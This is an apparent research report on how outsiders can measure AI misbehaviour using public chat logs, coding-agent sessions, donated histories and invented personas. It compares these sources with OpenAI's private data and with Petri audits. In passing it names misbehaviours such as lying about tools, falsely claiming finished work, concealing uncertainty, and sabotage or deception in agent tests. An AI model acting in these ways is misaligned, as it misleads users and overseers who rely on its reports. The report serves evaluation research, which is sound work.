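WildChat predicts misbehaviour tied to agentic work much less accurately. Sheahan and Carroll put six misbehaviours in this group, including lying about tools, promising to work in the background and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. They report errors about 37 times larger than for the other categories. That figure can't be on the same scale as the averages, because the post covers only eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six, and the average error for all eight was 3.6. A few extreme misses may explain the larger figure. But predictions for this group were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows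 for the small number of failures. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where people do far less agentic work than in Codex, so even these results are weak evidence about coding agents.

### Grading without the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders could read the models' full reasoning, which outsiders usually can't. Outsiders can judge hateful or violent replies nearly as well without it, but dishonesty is harder to judge.

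When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with three models and a handful of categories could easily miss a real effect. With the two extra models in the blog post, the error rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. A confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the hidden reasoning expressed doubt, so better grading instructions may not help much.

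### Only OpenAI could run this check

OpenAI measured the error in the WildChat estimates by comparing them with real rates from roughly 200,000 or more private conversations per model. Only a company with the logs can make this comparison, and only for its own models. Williams and colleagues say WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well, because its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models. They encourage other companies to run the same test. Without it, a researcher who replays WildChat with Claude or Gemini can't know how accurate the results are.

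Outsiders would probably get worse results even with OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll ran the WildChat replays through the same safety systems as the live service, but a researcher using the API may get replies without ChatGPT's filters and standing instructions. The researcher also has to write and check new graders.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. In real use, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm 3.7 times in 100,000 replies. With 100,000 replays, a researcher could expect about four cases, too few to tell whether another model is safer.

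### Fifteen models from four companies

Anyone can give the same public conversations to models from different companies, which no company can do with its private logs. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They didn't give it OpenAI's list of misbehaviours, because companies disagree about what a model may say.

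They then compared the ranking with scores from Petri, the testing tool that invents its scenarios. The scores come from *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay in which Jan Leike of Anthropic calls this kind of automated audit "very imperfect" but the best measure available. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order in both.

This close agreement is surprising because the tests are so different. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 181 scenarios meant to provoke behaviour such as deception or help with misuse. WildChat consists mostly of brief, ordinary chats. In 3% of the sample, the user only said hello.

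Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri and don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. In the second case, both tests mainly measure general quality. Newer models also tended to do better on both tests, so ranking the models by release date would probably reproduce some of the agreement.

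If the WildChat and Petri tests both mostly reflect ordinary faults, a model could rank well on both and still sabotage its developer in some rare situation. That matters to anyone who wants to use WildChat as an easy way to detect serious danger. Researchers could investigate what the tests reflect by comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for each kind of behaviour instead of its overall score.

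The choice of judge may also have affected the ranking. GPT-5.4 may favour models trained on OpenAI's policies, a risk that Sheahan and Carroll call "marking its own homework". Using o3 as the judge instead reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it could share this bias. Petri 2.0 averages the scores of judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, an approach outsiders could easily copy. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see its results as neutral.

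### Newer public conversations

WildChat-4.8M, a later version of the collection, has about 4.7 million conversations and runs to July 2025. Suh and colleagues trained a second user simulator on its newer conversations and kept that simulator for testing. The newer conversations should be closer to current use, but OpenAI's test used the older version, so nobody knows how much the newer data would reduce the error.

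The larger collection still reveals little about how people's use changes over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 95% of the collection's 2.6 million users had only one conversation. Just 837 had at least 100 conversations and at least 90 days of activity. These numbers are rough because WildChat has no accounts. People also know in advance that their chats will become public, which may affect what they write.

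A collection called *sharetrawl* is more current and covers more assistants. In September 2026, it held 244,484 conversations from nine services, including ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude, with more than 100,000 of them from that year. Its maintainers search the web for posts in which people link to their own chats. People tend to share what is funny, impressive or outrageous, so the collection can't show how common a failure is. These people chose to make their chats public, but they didn't agree to take part in research. If they ask for a conversation to be removed, the maintainers delete it from the collection and its history, but have to rely on other researchers to delete their own copies.

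### Public records of coding agents

Coding agents leave more public evidence than most other agents because many developers work publicly. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish them. The sessions include the agents' tool calls, and more than 6,600 also include some of the agents' reasoning. Most developers haven't installed the tool that logs these sessions, so the collection represents early adopters.

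*AgentLogs* (2026) is far larger, with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 public software projects, though nearly all involve GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. The paper argues that SWE-chat over-represents successful work because developers have to save and publish their sessions. It also describes an earlier collection, TraceLab, whose creators removed the prompts, tool inputs and agent output before release, which protects the developers but leaves almost nothing to replay.

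AgentLogs keeps all of this and links each session to the accounts of the people involved, so an attacker doesn't need to re-identify anyone. This may be acceptable for developers who already work under their own names, but it wouldn't be for people who use an agent to sort their medical bills.

### Conversations that users donate

Users can download their own chat history and give it to researchers. In the EU, they have a legal right to a copy of their data. Karnam and colleagues collected 138,231 ChatGPT conversations from 300 people this way. The donated histories covered an average of 714 days, compared with 333 for a sample of WildChat's most active users. The donated conversations were also more than twice as long.

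The donors had written their messages before they heard of the study, so it couldn't have influenced what they wrote. In their histories, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% early on to almost 50% later. Over time, people also became more likely to reveal personal information and to treat the assistant as a companion. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, so some of these figures may reflect its errors.

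The main weakness is that donors are unusual people. Of the 2,884 participants in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 completed the study and donated their history. The researchers invited those 767 to a follow-up, and 425 donated again. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, and 61% of their donors were men.

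The bias doesn't always leave out vulnerable people. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, donated their conversations. People with lower well-being and those who confided more in the chatbot were more likely to donate, while the most intensive users were less likely to. Because the people who didn't donate had also answered the study's survey, the researchers could estimate each person's chance of donating and adjust their analysis for it. This method can't correct for differences that the survey didn't cover. Donors could remove sensitive passages before sharing their conversations, which protects them but may remove what a safety researcher most wants to see.

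Donation can reach people whom other collections often miss. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. According to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), which uses the same collection, the researchers paid donors above the local minimum wage. Payments can be small. Karnam and colleagues paid $7 for the survey and conversations, and up to $12 if donors also gave files and feedback. Even at the top rate, paying 300 donors would cost $3,600, although secure storage, ethical review and staff time cost more.

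Donated histories are among the most revealing data researchers can hold. If the fictional nurse donated hers, they would see all three conversations together and could study how the seizure, the shortage of tablets and the tribunal were connected. She could consent for herself, but not for her head teacher, who also appears in what she writes.

Researchers therefore tend to keep donated histories to themselves. Karnam and colleagues store theirs on secure servers, do not share them, and will delete them within three years of the project's end. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned donors that a breach of confidentiality was still possible, and the researchers removed identifying details, such as places, from the messages they quoted. These precautions make sense, but they prevent other researchers from checking the findings or replaying the conversations with a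 new model.

### Personas invented without private data

Developers can avoid most of these risks by inventing their users. *Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 1.4 million medical notes, legal letters, text messages and other private documents about invented people. It started from no real information except a public list of first names. Seven people judged 113 of 128 invented documents natural and coherent, and 111 of 128 written by people.

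Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 search the web for 1,000 of the profiles to check whether the models had accidentally described real people. GPT-5 classified none of them as real. With this sample size, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or about 4,000 of the 1.4 million profiles, and a web search would miss people with little information about them online. The risk is still far lower than with real conversations.

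The weakness of invented people is that their demographics reflect how they were generated rather than a real population. In Privasis, 59% of the profiles are female, 95% are from outside the US, and adults of every age are equally common. A developer can correct these proportions with census or survey figures, but those don't show who asks an assistant for help or what they ask about.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) draws its personas from a large US government health survey. Each persona copies one unnamed respondent's combination of answers, so they are less private than wholly invented ones. Claude played 240 of the personas in conversations with a chatbot, using instructions a psychotherapist helped write. Another model then looked for 21 facts about each persona, and the researchers compared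 the results with transcripts of real counselling sessions.

The amount of information was almost the same, with evidence of 9.03 facts per simulated chat and 9.11 per real session. But the facts themselves were different:

| Fact the conversation revealed | Simulated chats | Real counselling sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| How depressed the person is | 85.8% | 27.4% |
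| Occupation | 45.0% | 25.9% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% |
| Education | 27.9% | 59.9% |

The simulated users talked like patients describing symptoms, even though they were instructed to treat personal information as private. Except for their jobs, they revealed less about their lives. Their emotions also changed much less from one message to the next.

Some of the difference may come from the comparison itself. People talk differently to a counsellor than to a chatbot, and the transcripts are public examples of varying quality, not a representative sample. A fairer comparison would need real chatbot conversations about mental health, which outsiders don't have.

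In a safety test, this bias could make an assistant look better than it is, because a user who describes clear symptoms is easier to recognise as in trouble than one who mentions a bad week and changes the subject. Checking only how much the simulated users disclose would not reveal the bias, because the totals matched.

### Comparing the sources

| Source | Main costs | Likely bias | Consent | Risk of re-identification |
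|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M | Model use and grading | Enthusiasts, mostly with one conversation | Given before chatting | High, because copies are public |
| Shared links | Model use and filtering | Striking or amusing chats | To publication, not to research | High, because the text includes personal details |
| Public coding sessions | Recreating code and tools | Open projects and early adopters | Opt-in for SWE-chat; otherwise varies | Often no need, because accounts are visible |
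| Donated histories | Payments, secure storage and ethical review | People willing to share years of chats | Explicit, for a particular study | High for anyone who gets the data |
| Invented personas | Model use and expert review | The model's habits and the designer's choices | Usually not needed | Very low if wholly invented |

A researcher can combine sources to offset some of their weaknesses. For example, an expert could invent a patient's circumstances, and a simulator trained on WildChat could write the patient's messages in a style learned from real people. The researcher would still have to check that the simulator doesn't just list the patient's symptoms.

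### Which safety questions can outsiders answer?

Outsiders can evaluate common failures in ordinary chat reasonably well. They can replay WildChat to find frequent problems, compare several companies' models on the same messages, and notice when a new model does much worse than the last. Large differences between models are more trustworthy than exact failure rates, especially if judges from several companies agree. Researchers can give more weight to failures visible in the reply, such as hateful text, than to those that depend on the model's reasoning.

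Long-term effects on vulnerable users are much harder to study. Replaying WildChat can't show them, since most of its users appear only once. Donated histories can show that someone confides in an assistant more often over two years, but not whether the assistant caused this or whether the person was becoming lonelier anyway. Researchers would need to measure donors' well-being several times, and ideally compare people randomly assigned to different assistants. They can use invented users to test whether an assistant stays safe through a long conversation with someone in crisis, but not to learn whether real people end up better or worse, because a simulated person has no life outside the conversation.

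Outsiders can study real failures of coding agents directly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and from chat histories that developers stored in public projects. Replaying those sessions with a new model is often practical because earlier versions of a public project's code are usually still available. But developers who work in public differ from those who work inside companies, and nobody has compared failure rates in public sessions with those in private company logs.

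No comparable public collections exist for agents that handle people's email, money or medical records, so researchers have to build the setting themselves. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, extended Petri to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Anthropic says an add-on for the newest version of Petri can test a model with the same instructions and software that surround it in real use. These tests can show that an agent is capable of sabotage or deception in a given situation, but not how often it happens in real use, because the test designers decide how often each situation occurs.

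To estimate such rates, outsiders need a public set of agent sessions that someone has checked against real use. A company could check one as OpenAI did for WildChat, by replaying the public sessions and publishing how far the resulting rates differ from its own. It wouldn't have to release any private sessions.
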